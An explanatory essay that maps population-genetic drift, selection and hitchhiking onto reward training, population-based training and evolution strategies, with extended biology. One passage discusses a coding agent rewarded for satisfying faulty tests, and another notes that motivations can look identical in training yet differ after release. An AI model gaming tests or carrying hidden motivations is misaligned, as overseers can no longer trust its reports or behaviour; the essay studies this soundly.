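# Selection and Random Drift in AI Training: When a Reward Instils the Intended Trait and When It Fixes an Arbitrary One

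## Selection, drift and how they map onto model training

Training a model by reward is a form of selection. The developer samples the model's behaviour, scores the samples, and adjusts the model so that whatever scored well becomes more common. Population geneticists, who use mathematics to study how inherited traits spread, have worked on similar processes for about a century. A basic result in their field is that a useless trait can take over a population, because which individuals reproduce depends partly on luck. Several AI training methods have the same structure, so useless traits can take over in them too.

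Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be polite, using a grader that gives polite replies a higher score. After several thousand updates the chatbot is polite, but it also opens many of its replies with "What a lovely question", which nobody asked for. The reward evidently produced the politeness, but it is harder to say whether it also produced the phrase. The grader may have given slightly higher scores to replies that contained it, the chatbot's polite replies may have tended to contain it from the start, or it may have happened to appear in a few replies that scored well early on and spread from there. The finished chatbot would look much the same in each case. This example is invented, but OpenAI has had a real one, in which models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

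A variant is one of the forms a trait can take, in this case opening with the phrase or opening some other way. Its frequency is the share of the population that has it. Selection is a systematic change in frequency that occurs because the variant affects what the developer keeps or reinforces. Drift is a change in frequency caused by chance in a finite sample, with no preferred direction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates the difference between drift and selection with an urn of coloured balls. When a blindfolded person draws a handful, colour plays no part in the draw, but a small handful will often have different proportions from the urn, while a large one seldom will. A person who takes off the blindfold and picks out the red balls is selecting. If the blindfolded person repeatedly refills the urn in the proportions of the last handful and draws again,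 the proportions wander up and down until only one colour is left. This is called fixation, and nothing can change after it unless somebody adds a new colour. In a language model fixation is only approximate, since the model still gives other openings some tiny probability, but an opening too rare to turn up among the samples cannot earn a reward.

A useless variant can still take over a population by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats a body of text as a population of words and gives the classical result that a neutral word holding k of M positions eventually takes over all of them with probability k/M. A word in 10 of 1,000 positions therefore has a one per cent chance. That chance is small for any one word, but some word must eventually take over, and if all the words are neutral, which one does so is arbitrary.

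Philosophers of biology disagree about how to distinguish drift from selection. Suppose the grader generally scores polite replies higher, but in one batch the rude ones score higher by chance. Roberta Millstein, whose account the encyclopedia describes, would call this selection with an improbable outcome, because politeness still affected the scores. Population geneticists usually count the expected part of the change as selection and the deviation from it as drift. This second definition suits model training better, because a single noisy reward nearly always produces both.

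### How three training methods sample, score and keep

Reinforcement learning from rewards is the most common of the methods, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used form of it. As *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes GRPO, the model writes a group of responses, called rollouts, to one prompt, a grader scores each rollout, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training can change, to make rollouts that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

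The likeness to selection here is mathematical. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that GRPO with an error-free grader reduces to "pure selection", in which probability moves from below-average types of answer to above-average ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs the replicator equation, which describes how strategies spread in an evolving population, with the limit of a learning update as its steps become vanishingly small. Its gloss on the pair is "Grow what is above average". Both results describe smooth average motion and leave out the error that comes from sampling a handful of rollouts, and it is this error that produces drift. (*Rate or Fate?* does use the word "drift", but for the directed trend, which is the opposite of what geneticists mean.)

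In population-based training (PBT), the developer trains many models side by side. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used between 10 and 80 models for game-playing tasks. Each model learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the result and adjusts the weights accordingly. Every so often, the algorithm ranks the models by their last ten episodes of play. A model in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of a randomly chosen model in the top fifth, multiplies each setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and continues training. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that allowed copying only when the difference in scores was statistically significant. They count it as a benefit that agents "lucky in environment exploration" spread quickly through the population. This helps to find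 high scores, but it also spreads whatever else a lucky agent has picked up.

Evolution strategies (ES) train a model without gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a language model, added random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model towards the noise patterns that scored well, weighting each pattern by its score, and discarded the copies. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more on far smaller networks, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the success with 30 as breaking a long-held assumption. A weight that doesn't affect the score still changes at every step, because the 30 noise patterns do not cancel exactly. These changes are random in direction, and their typical size shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies.

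| | Reward training (GRPO) | Population-based training | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One rollout | One model, with its weights and settings | One randomly perturbed copy of the model |
| Generation | One update of the weights | The interval between rounds of copying | One update of the parent model |
| Fitness | Reward compared with the group's average | Recent average score, ranked against the other models | Reward compared with the other copies |
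| Inheritance | New weights make high-scoring rollouts more probable | The better model's weights replace the worse model's | The parent absorbs a score-weighted blend of all the perturbations |
| Population size | Rollouts per prompt and prompts per update | Number of models in training | Number of perturbed copies |

The bottom row gives head counts, but drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. The two can differ a good deal. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, the effective size depends on how much of the text is replaced at each step. Replacing a tenth of the positions at a time, instead of all of them as in the standard model, makes it about five times larger. A low learning rate should have a similar effect in reward training, because each update then moves the model only slightly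 and the errors of successive batches partly cancel. A group of eight rollouts should therefore cause less drift than its size suggests, though it is still a small sample.

The word "population" has two meanings in the table. In reward training, it is the range of responses that one model might give, and the rollouts are a sample from it. In PBT, it is a set of whole models. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), which applies population genetics to AI, uses both meanings. In its simplest case, a new model learns from a finite sample of an older model's output, without any reward. The individuals are the sampled items, and the result exactly matches the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of drift in genetics. Real networks depart from it. The text-like sequence generators that Gilestro trained spread probability onto items they had never seen and lost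 variety more slowly than drift predicts, while an image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Neural networks therefore copy with a bias that differs between architectures.

Selection can act within one model or among whole models, and the difference matters in practice. An update to one model can in principle make it more polite without changing how often it uses the phrase, if some rollouts show one trait without the other. Copying a whole model can't separate the two, because it copies all the weights. Most laboratories that never use PBT still choose among whole models, since they test candidates before release and revise the training when they dislike the result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats training as competition among patterns of computation inside a model, counts this as a further round of selection.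 Such a round usually has few candidates.

### Drift, hitchhiking and misdirected selection

An unintended trait can rise by drift alone, by hitchhiking or by misdirected selection. In hitchhiking, the trait has no effect on the score but occurs together with something that does. In misdirected selection, the reward reliably favours something other than the intended trait. Some invented numbers for the polite chatbot show how more data affects each of the three differently.

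Suppose that scores scatter around their true value with a standard deviation of 1, that politeness adds 0.3 to a reply's score, and that the phrase adds nothing. Half the replies contain the phrase, independently of how polite they are. In a group of eight, the average scores of the four replies with the phrase and the four without it will typically differ by about 0.7 through luck alone, more than twice the effect of politeness. The update will then make the phrase more or less likely, depending on which four scored higher. With 800 replies, the accidental difference falls to about 0.07, and the effect of politeness is easy to detect. The right remedy for drift is more samples per update, or repeated grading of the same replies if the noise comes from the grader.

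If four fifths of the replies with the phrase are polite, but only one fifth of those without it are, replies with the phrase score 0.18 higher on average, even though the phrase itself still adds nothing. A larger sample does not remove this difference, so the phrase spreads by hitchhiking on politeness. The hitchhiking ends when nearly every reply is polite and the phrase no longer marks the better ones, but by then the phrase is common and nothing makes it rarer. The developer has to break the association, for instance by including plenty of polite replies without the phrase in training.

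If the grader itself gives an extra 0.1 to replies with the phrase, selection is misdirected. In groups of eight, the noise in any one update is much larger than this bonus. In groups of 800, the bonus is larger than the noise, so the extra samples that reduce drift also make the phrase spread more reliably. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the more serious example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. An agent that writes only correct code scores lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. The essay proposes either correcting the reward or changing the training instructions to match what is actually rewarded. The second approach, called inoculation prompting, is meant to preserve the habit of following instructions despite a flawed reward.

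Reward also cannot select between motivations that produce the same scores, so the sampling between them is blindfolded in the urn's sense. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay, points out that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but very different behaviour after release. Chance may settle which motivation the model ends up with, but so may the biases that the original essay calls implicit priors, such as habits from the model's earlier training on human text. We cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

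### Does gradient training resemble breeding?

How much of this applies to real training depends on how closely training resembles evolution, which writers on AI alignment dispute. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers who design a machine from first principles, and they expect the results to be as messy as evolution's. Others compare training to selective breeding. A breeder controls the animals' surroundings and decides which of them reproduce, much as a developer chooses the training data and decides what earns reward. On this view, dogs are a better precedent and a fairly encouraging one, because people bred them to live with humans and most breeds seldom attack unprovoked.

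One objection to both comparisons is that evolution shapes behaviour only indirectly. It selects genomes, but a genome shapes a brain that then does its own learning, so genes determine behaviour only loosely. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* roughly estimates that a human brain, at two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while the genome gets one small adjustment. Death then erases all of the brain's updates except what culture passes on. AI training has no such split between an outer loop of selection and an inner loop of learning. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so a developer who controls the reward controls the outcome much more directly than evolution or any breeder ever did.

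Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent is direct, but they draw the opposite conclusion about whether this makes the intended trait more likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the supplements, they note that natural selection had to encode everything in a genome of about 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of weights with every batch of text. They think evolution's tighter limit is part of why it found simple solutions such as real friendliness, and that the looser limit on gradient descent leaves room for many others.

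Mathematical results support part of the analogy between model training and evolution. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that changing a network's weights at random, and keeping changes with a probability that depends on how they affect the error, is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise when the changes are small. The noise disappears when averaged over many independent runs, but a developer releases a model from a single run, which retains the effects of chance in that run. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the noise in this proof comes from statistical physics and does not model genetic drift. Grimmer shows that ordinary gradient methods faithfully simulate an evolving asexual population if they include a particular form of noise, which depends on the mutation rate and on changes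 in the population's variance. Ordinary training does not add that noise. The comparison with selection is therefore well supported, but the amount of drift has to be worked out from the training method's own sources of chance rather than taken from a biological formula.

The objection about slack does defeat part of the drift argument. Gradient descent does not depend on lucky mutations, and it can combine information from thousands of rollouts in one update, which a breeder cannot do with thousands of dogs. But the objection has little force against ES, which uses no gradients, or against the copying step in PBT, which is almost literally breeding.

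In gradient training, chance still enters through the score. Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, works out precisely how to make a given rollout more probable, but not why that rollout scored well. The reward is estimated from a finite number of rollouts, on a finite number of prompts, by a grader that makes mistakes, and a precise update carries the errors in that estimate into the weights along with the signal. An update also cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the rollouts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without certain kinds of cheating for this reason, although the reward would have favoured such cheating. Whether the errors matter in a given run depends on how large a trait's advantage is relative to the sampling noise. Population genetics describes this dependence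 exactly in its formula for the probability of fixation.

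## Population-genetic theory of weak and noisy selection

The formula rests on a model of reproduction that Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright worked out around 1930. It describes a population of N haploid organisms, which each have one copy of every gene, inherited from a single parent. Some have variant A of a gene, the rest have variant B, and p is the frequency of A. Each of the N offspring in the next generation has a parent drawn at random from the whole current generation, so by chance one parent may have three offspring and another none. The old generation then dies.

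If five organisms out of ten have A, the number with A in the next generation follows the same distribution as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. It is exactly five only about a quarter of the time. If it is seven, the next draw starts from 70 per cent, with no tendency to return to 50 per cent. If A has frequency p in a population of size N, the change in frequency over one generation has a mean of zero and a variance of p(1 − p)/N. At a frequency of 50 per cent, the standard deviation is about 16 percentage points in a population of 10 and 1.6 points in a population of 1,000.

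The zero mean explains why a neutral variant's chance of fixation equals its starting frequency. As *Structural Drift* notes, the expected number of copies never changes. A ends at a frequency of 1 with probability u and at 0 otherwise, so its expected final frequency is u, which must equal its starting frequency p. Tracing ancestry backwards gives the same result. After enough time, the whole population descends from a single member of the present generation. Without selection, every member is equally likely to be that ancestor, and a fraction p of them have A.

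### Kimura's formula

Now suppose A is useful, so the model draws each carrier of A with weight 1 + s and each carrier of B with weight 1, where s is the selection coefficient. The chance that a given offspring has A rises from p to about p + sp(1 − p).

Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, an online exposition of the theory, compares the effect of a selective advantage s, which shifts a variant's frequency by about s per generation, with random fluctuations of about 1/√N in a population of size N. In a population of 1,000 where the variant starts at 50 per cent, a 1 per cent advantage adds only 0.25 percentage points per generation on average, against random changes of 1.6 points. Selection still outweighs drift over time because its effects add up in one direction, while the random changes partly cancel. Over t generations, selection's contribution grows with t and drift's only with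 the square root of t, so the two are equal after about 40 generations. Drift alone would need about 1,400 generations to fix either variant, which leaves selection enough time to determine the outcome.

With an advantage of 0.01 per cent, selection would need some 400,000 generations for its effect to match that of drift, and one variant will have taken over by chance long before then. In a population of size N, drift takes on the order of N generations to fix a variant, so selection must have a noticeable effect within about N generations, which requires the advantage s to be well above 1/N.

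Motoo Kimura's formula of 1962 makes the rule precise. Let u(p) be the chance that A eventually takes over from frequency p. One generation later the frequency has changed by some small random amount, and u(p) must equal the average of u over the possible new frequencies. Expanding that average for small changes gives

(mean change) × u′(p) + ½ × (variance of the change) × u″(p) = 0.

The mean is sp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves s·u′(p) + u″(p)/(2N) = 0. The slope u′(p) must therefore be proportional to exp(−2Nsp). Since u is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, the solution is

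u = (1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns)).

For N = 1,000 it gives these values:

| Selection coefficient s | Ns | Chance of fixation from 50% | Chance of fixation from a single copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.23% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.10% |
| −0.001 | −1 | 26.9% | 0.03% |

From an even start, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage is almost certain to prevail, while one with a 0.01 per cent advantage wins only slightly more than half the time. The probability of winning changes gradually between the two. Casillas and Barbadilla (2017), in *Molecular Population Genetics*, put the borderline at Ns = 1, where the better variant still loses more than a quarter of the time. At Ns = 3 it loses about one time in twenty.

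The last column shows that a useful variant usually disappears if it starts as a single copy, even with a 1 per cent advantage. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, put the chance of loss in the first generation at about 37 per cent. As the population grows, a single copy's chance of fixation levels off at about 2s, but more such copies arise, so one of them is likely to succeed sooner.

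### Effective population size

Real populations drift more than a Wright–Fisher population with the same number of members, often much more. Geneticists therefore calculate the strength of drift from the effective population size, Ne, instead of N. Joshi and colleagues give the probability that a single new copy fixes in a haploid population as (1 − exp(−2Ne·s/N)) / (1 − exp(−2Ne·s)), where N matters only because it sets the starting frequency, 1/N. For selection to be effective, s must therefore be well above 1/Ne.

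Ne is often low because population size fluctuates. Over several generations, Ne is the harmonic mean of the sizes, which small values dominate. A population that has 1,000 members for nine generations and 10 members for one has an Ne of about 92, although its average size is 901. Unequal reproduction also lowers Ne. Even in Peter Buri's laboratory fly populations, which the next section describes, 16 flies drifted as much as an ideal population of 11.5 would.

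### Nearly neutral mutations and the drift barrier

In 1968 Kimura proposed the neutral theory, which holds that most genetic differences between species are neutral and became fixed by drift. If each organism has a neutral mutation with probability μ, a population of N organisms produces Nμ of them per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. N cancels, so neutral changes accumulate at rate μ regardless of population size.

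Tomoko Ohta's 1973 nearly neutral theory added slightly harmful mutations, whose rate of fixation does depend on population size. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1 per cent is effectively neutral in a population of 100, where it becomes fixed about 90 per cent as often as a neutral one. The figure falls to 31 per cent in a population of 1,000 and to practically zero in a population of 10,000, where selection reliably removes the mutation.

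The best evidence for Ohta's theory comes from comparisons between species. Galtier (2024) reports in *Half a Century of Controversy* that mutations altering a protein accumulate faster, relative to those that leave it unchanged, in animals and plants that probably have small effective populations. Effective size is hard to measure in the wild, so these studies use stand-ins such as body size and lifespan. Galtier still considers it beyond dispute that drift is important in protein evolution.

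Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis applies the same reasoning to how far selection can improve a trait. Suppose that selection gradually improves the machinery that copies DNA. As errors become rarer, each further improvement brings a smaller benefit, and once the benefit falls below about 1/Ne, drift prevents further progress. The machinery should therefore be more accurate in species with large effective populations. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* notes that mutation rates are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with enormous populations than in vertebrates, as Lynch predicts. It finds the explanation less convincing for differences among mammals.

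There is also evidence against the hypothesis. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates where the barrier should lie for a range of organisms and finds mutation rates well above it in all of them. In baker's yeast the rate is more than 3,000 times the estimated barrier. If the estimates are right, something other than drift stopped mutation rates from falling long before they reached the barrier. Genome size is another doubtful case. Lynch attributes the large genomes of complex organisms to weak selection against useless DNA, but Galtier describes the evidence from comparisons in animals and plants as mixed. Drift limits adaptation in principle, but an imperfect trait is not by itself evidence that the limit has been reached.

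### Individual luck and shared luck

Chance can affect each organism separately, as when lightning kills one deer, or all carriers of a variant in the same generation, as when a dry year favours deep-rooted plants. A larger population averages out the first kind of chance but not the second.

Accidents that affect organisms independently increase the variance in the number of offspring. In the Wright–Fisher model, each organism has one offspring on average, with a variance of about one. If the variance is V, the effective population size Ne is roughly N/V, where N is the actual number of organisms. For example, if 100 organisms in a population of 1,000 have ten offspring each by luck and the others have none, the variance is 9, and the population drifts as much as a Wright–Fisher population of about 111.

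Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, modelled the case in which every individual meets its own random conditions in each generation. If fitness has mean f and variance V across those conditions, the effective population size Ne is about N/(1 + V/f²). A standard deviation of half the mean reduces Ne by a fifth, and one equal to the mean halves it. The reduction is fairly mild, and a larger N makes up for it.

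Separate accidents also slightly favour variants whose fitness varies less. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* derives a term for this effect, with a strength proportional to 1/N. In simulations with 128 individuals, Ferretti and colleagues found that even this small effect shifted the population noticeably towards generalists, which did moderately well in every condition but had a slightly lower average fitness than the specialists they displaced.

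Shared luck makes the selection coefficient s vary from one generation to the next. If s has a standard deviation of σ, this variation adds σ²p²(1 − p)² to the variance of the change in the frequency p. Unlike the variance from drift, this term does not shrink as the population size N grows. With σ = 0.05 and p = 0.5, it is somewhat smaller than the drift variance in a population of 1,000, but about 600 times the drift variance in a population of a million.

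More generations do help. Selection multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1 + s in each generation, and s varies between generations, so the long-run direction depends on the average of log(1 + s). If a variant gains 50 per cent in good generations and loses 40 per cent in bad ones, and the two are equally common, its average advantage is 5 per cent. It still declines, because one good and one bad generation together multiply its ratio by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

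Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, derived formulas for the chance of fixation in large populations where selection fluctuates around an average. In the simplest case, with an average log advantage of s₀, independent fluctuations and an even start, the chance works out at roughly

u = 1 / (1 + (Nσ²)^(−2s₀/σ²)).

In a population of a million, with an average advantage (s₀) of 0.1 per cent and fluctuations (σ) of 10 per cent, the better variant wins about 86 per cent of the time. Under constant selection it would be practically certain to win. Increasing the population to a billion raises its chance only to about 96 per cent. The chance of the wrong outcome falls exponentially with population size under constant selection, but only as a power of population size when selection fluctuates, and the exponent is small when s₀ is small compared with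 σ².

*Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* directly measured the size of the shared part by following more than 150 replicate lines in which two strains competed, some in constant and some in fluctuating salinity. The variance in selection was seven times higher in fluctuating salinity. Drift may account for part of the difference, because the fluctuations also caused the populations to crash.

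A grader can also introduce chance effects that many replies share. If its instructions happen to favour long replies one week, every long reply scores higher that week, and a larger batch does not average out the effect.

### Hitchhiking and genetic draft

Kimura's formula treats one gene in isolation, but John Maynard Smith and John Haigh showed in 1974 that when a favourable mutation spreads, neutral variants on the same chromosome spread with it. Recombination, the exchange of segments between chromosomes in sexual reproduction, can separate the neutral variants from the mutation if it happens soon enough. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* explains that the affected region may therefore be a small part of the genome in organisms that recombine, but in bacteria that do not, a single favourable mutation can eliminate variation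 across the whole chromosome.

In *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, Neher (2013) estimates that a favourable mutation takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to spread and carries along a region of about s/(ρ ln(Ns)) bases. Here N is the population size, s is the mutation's selective advantage, and ρ is the rate of recombination per base. In a population of a million, with an advantage of 1 per cent and a typical ρ of one in a hundred million, the spread takes about 900 generations and the region is about 100,000 bases long.

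Hitchhiking doesn't favour any particular neutral variant. If 30 per cent of a non-recombining population has the variant, there is a 30 per cent chance that the next successful mutation arises in one of its carriers, so its chance of fixation still equals its starting frequency. But hitchhiking takes only 900 generations to fix a neutral variant in this population, whereas drift would take on the order of a million.

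Mildly harmful variants gain more from hitchhiking. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.2 per cent has essentially no chance of fixation on its own in a population of a million. If a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent arises on the same chromosome, the pair has a net advantage of 0.8 per cent, and a single copy has about a 1.6 per cent chance of fixation. Selection on the pair is therefore more likely to fix the harmful mutation than drift is.

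John Gillespie coined the term genetic draft for the random changes that repeated hitchhiking causes. In a larger population drift is weaker, but more favourable mutations arise, and each one that spreads carries nearby genetic variants with it. Casillas and Barbadilla explain that draft therefore has a stronger effect than drift once the population is large enough, and that beyond this point genetic diversity hardly depends on population size.

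Draft may explain the long-standing puzzle of why neutral diversity varies much less among species than population size does. If diversity reflected drift alone, it should rise in proportion to population size. A survey of 167 species that Casillas and Barbadilla cite found that diversity varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000, while the numbers of individuals probably vary by a factor of at least a hundred million. Galtier lists other possible causes, including repeated population crashes and lower mutation rates in species with large populations, and considers them difficult to distinguish from draft. Patterns within genomes are better evidence for draft. In several species, diversity is lowest where recombination is rare, which is where hitchhiking should have the largest effect.

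Neher argues against treating draft as drift with a smaller Ne. In the Wright–Fisher model, a parent that has many offspring by chance does not pass that advantage on to them. Under draft, a variant that happens to be on a good chromosome benefits for many generations in a row, so its frequency changes are larger and more abrupt than under drift. In simulations in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, diversity at first fell at the rate expected from drift and then fell faster, so no single value of Ne fitted the whole curve.

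Without recombination, two favourable mutations that arise in different organisms also compete, and at most one can become fixed. Neher shows that most of the mutations that succeed in such populations arise in organisms that are already among the fittest, while an equally useful mutation in an average organism has almost no chance. The speed of adaptation therefore rises only slowly with population size, roughly with its logarithm. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* describes simulations by Gillespie in which harmful mutations linked to adapting genes can become fixed more often as the population grows, so a larger population is no protection against them.

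### The response to selective breeding

Breeders usually care about traits such as weight, which depend on many genes and vary continuously. George Price's equation of 1970 describes the change in the average of any such trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is the difference between its offspring's average and its own value. A bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring, so the first term measures selection. The second term measures how much offspring differ from their parents. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population, whatever the reason some individuals had more offspring than others. If large animals reproduced more by luck, that luck contributes to the covariance too.

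Suppose that a farmer's chickens weigh 2,000 grams on average at six weeks, and that the farmer breeds only from heavier birds, which average 2,300 grams. If all the chosen birds have equally many chicks, the selection term is the difference of 300 grams, which breeders call the selection differential, S. Some of the chosen birds were heavy because they ate well or hatched early, and their chicks do not inherit this. If the heritability h² is 0.3, the second term of Price's equation is −210 grams, and the chicks should average 2,090 grams. The response R is therefore 90 grams, as the breeder's equation gives directly:

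R = h²S = 0.3 × 300 = 90.

Noisy measurement reduces the response by lowering heritability. Suppose the birds' weights have a standard deviation of 250 grams, and an unreliable scale doubles the variance of the readings. Heritability falls to 0.15. Because the readings are more spread out, the apparent selection differential rises to about 424 grams if the farmer keeps the same proportion of birds. The response is 64 grams instead of 90. Progress is slower but still in the right direction, provided the scale's errors are independent of everything else about the birds.

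The breeder's equation gives only the expected response. Fruit of Preterition adds drift to the Price equation as a random term whose variance is proportional to 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective number of parents. For these chickens, the standard deviation of drift is about 31 grams if Ne is 20 and about 10 grams if it is 200. With 20 parents, a gain of 90 grams in one generation is large enough to distinguish from drift, but any trait that the farmer ignores drifts just as much.

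Drift also limits the total progress a breeder can make, because later selection, however careful, cannot recover useful variants that drift has eliminated. Alan Robertson showed in 1960 that the total response from the variation present at the start is at most 2Ne times R, the response in the first generation. Animals with two copies of each gene, such as chickens, lose a fraction 1/(2Ne) of their useful variation to drift each generation. If the response shrinks in the same proportion, the successive responses add up to 2Ne·R. For the chickens with an Ne of 20, the limit is 40 × 90 grams, or 3.6 kilograms, and half of it would come within about 28 generations. The breeder would usually get less, because selection itself also uses up variation.

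Robertson's result implies a trade-off between fast early progress and total long-run progress. If the farmer has 100 birds and breeds from the best 10, the first generation improves more than twice as much as it would if the farmer bred from the best 50. But breeding from 50 makes the long-run limit about 2.3 times as high, if Ne is roughly the number of parents. Breeding from half of the birds gives the highest limit. New mutations can slowly carry a population beyond the limit by supplying more variation.

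### Assumptions and the selectionist objection

Kimura's formula assumes that s, N and Ne stay constant until one variant takes over. Joshi and colleagues studied variants that change the size of the population, for instance by releasing a nutrient that every organism can use. A variant that increases the population can have a much better chance of fixation than the formula predicts, even if its own reproductive advantage is tiny. The effect depends mostly on what happens while the variant is rare, because that is when chance is most likely to eliminate it.

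The formula also assumes that no mutations arise between the two variants, so fixation is permanent. If mutations occasionally convert A into B and B into A, the population is nearly all A or nearly all B most of the time, and occasionally switches between these states. It spends about exp(2Ns) times as long with the better variant. The ratio is about 7 to 1 at Ns = 1 and 1.2 to 1 at Ns = 0.1. The threshold is the same as before, but fixation of the worse variant is no longer permanent. This version is closer to a language model, in which fixation is only approximate.

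Many biologists think that drift matters less in nature than this theory suggests. Kern and Hahn, in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, argue that the evidence for Kimura's neutral theory was unreliable from the start, and that modern genome data show adaptive variation everywhere, which refutes the idea that the theory applies universally. Galtier agrees that the data contradict the claim that nearly all fixed differences are neutral. Estimates of the share of adaptive protein changes range from almost none to about 90 per cent, depending on the species, genes and method.

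Siliang Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, analysed measurements of how individual mutations affect fitness. They concluded that about 1 per cent of mutations that alter a protein are beneficial, far more than the neutral theory allows. They propose that few of these become fixed because the environment changes first and makes them harmful. In their model, selection favours such a mutation at times, but it is harmful on average over many generations, so evolution can look neutral even though selection is strong throughout. The measurements came from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, and Jianzhi Zhang, one of the researchers, acknowledges in SciTechDaily's report that animals may differ.

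Selectionists dispute how many mutations in nature have an Ns near or below one, but their objection leaves Kimura's formula intact. We cannot infer from it how many of a language model's traits fall in that range, because this depends on the rewards and the sampling in each training run. Frequent selection also does not make the fate of a given trait less arbitrary. Selectionists often explain the loss of neutral diversity by hitchhiking, and *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* replies that if hitchhiking is as common as they believe, selection must be even worse at removing slightly harmful mutations.

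## Breeding experiments and tests that separate selection from drift

In a laboratory, a biologist can start many identical populations and count how often each variant takes over, which nobody can do with the history of a wild species. Similarly, a developer can train a model several times with different seeds.

### Buri's fly populations

Peter Buri did this with fruit flies in 1956. He followed two variants of an eye-colour gene, bw and bw75, because a fly's eyes showed which combination it carried. Every population started with equal numbers of the two variants. In each generation, Buri picked eight females and eight males at random and moved them to a new container to breed. He used 212 populations in total, according to a tutorial for the software package `evolved`.

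Lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013) show the results for 105 of them over 19 generations. Geneticists measure the variation in a population by its heterozygosity, the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ. Heterozygosity began at 0.5, and in an ideal population of 16 flies, with 32 copies of the gene, drift should have reduced it to about 0.27 by the end. The actual decline was closer to the curve for 23 copies, which ends at about 0.21. The effective size of 11.5 flies comes from that curve.

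Textbooks usually show the other 107 populations. In the figures they give, bw75 had taken over 28 populations by generation 19 and disappeared from 30, while the remaining 49 still had both variants. Drift predicts an even split like this when the two variants start out equally common.

The two variants may not have been exactly equal, because Buri's split rules out a 5 per cent advantage but not a 1 per cent one. With roughly 20 effective copies of the gene per population, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage should take over about 73 per cent of the time, or in 42 of the 58 populations that became uniform. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage should take over in only about 32 of the 58, too few to distinguish from luck.

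### Selection in small and large populations

If drift limits what a breeder can achieve, as Robertson's theory holds, larger populations should respond more to the same selection. Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968), in *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, tested this by selecting flies for the number of abdominal bristles over 50 generations, with 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents. The total response generally rose with the product of population size and strength of selection, as the theory predicts. The most direct evidence came from splitting lines after 16 generations. Sublines with fewer parents immediately fell behind the lines they came from and responded much less from then on, although selection was equally intense.

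Jones and colleagues found that their results agreed poorly with the detailed predictions of the mathematical models, apparently because a few genes with large effects produced much of the response. Replicate lines also often differed in their results, especially those with smaller populations. In *Increased Selection Response in Larger Populations*, Weber (1990) selected for the height of the wing tip over 55 generations, using a much wider range of population sizes, with 40, 200 or 1,000 selected parents. Larger populations again showed a greater response.

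Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, measured how far identical experiments can diverge. He divided a strain of mice into six replicates and kept three lines in each: one bred for high weight at six weeks, one bred for low weight and one unselected. Every line had eight breeding pairs and an effective size of about 32. Over the first ten generations, the realised heritability (the response per unit of selection applied) averaged 40 per cent in the high-weight lines. It ranged from 25 to 46 per cent among individual high-weight lines and from 16 to 50 per cent among low-weight lines. Selection reliably determined the direction of change, but drift strongly affected its speed.

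A breeder with only one line would have underestimated this uncertainty. The usual standard error, which reflects how much a line's generations scatter around its own trend, was less than half the error Falconer calculated from the differences between replicates. Similarly, a smooth learning curve from a single training run is poor evidence of where another run would end up.

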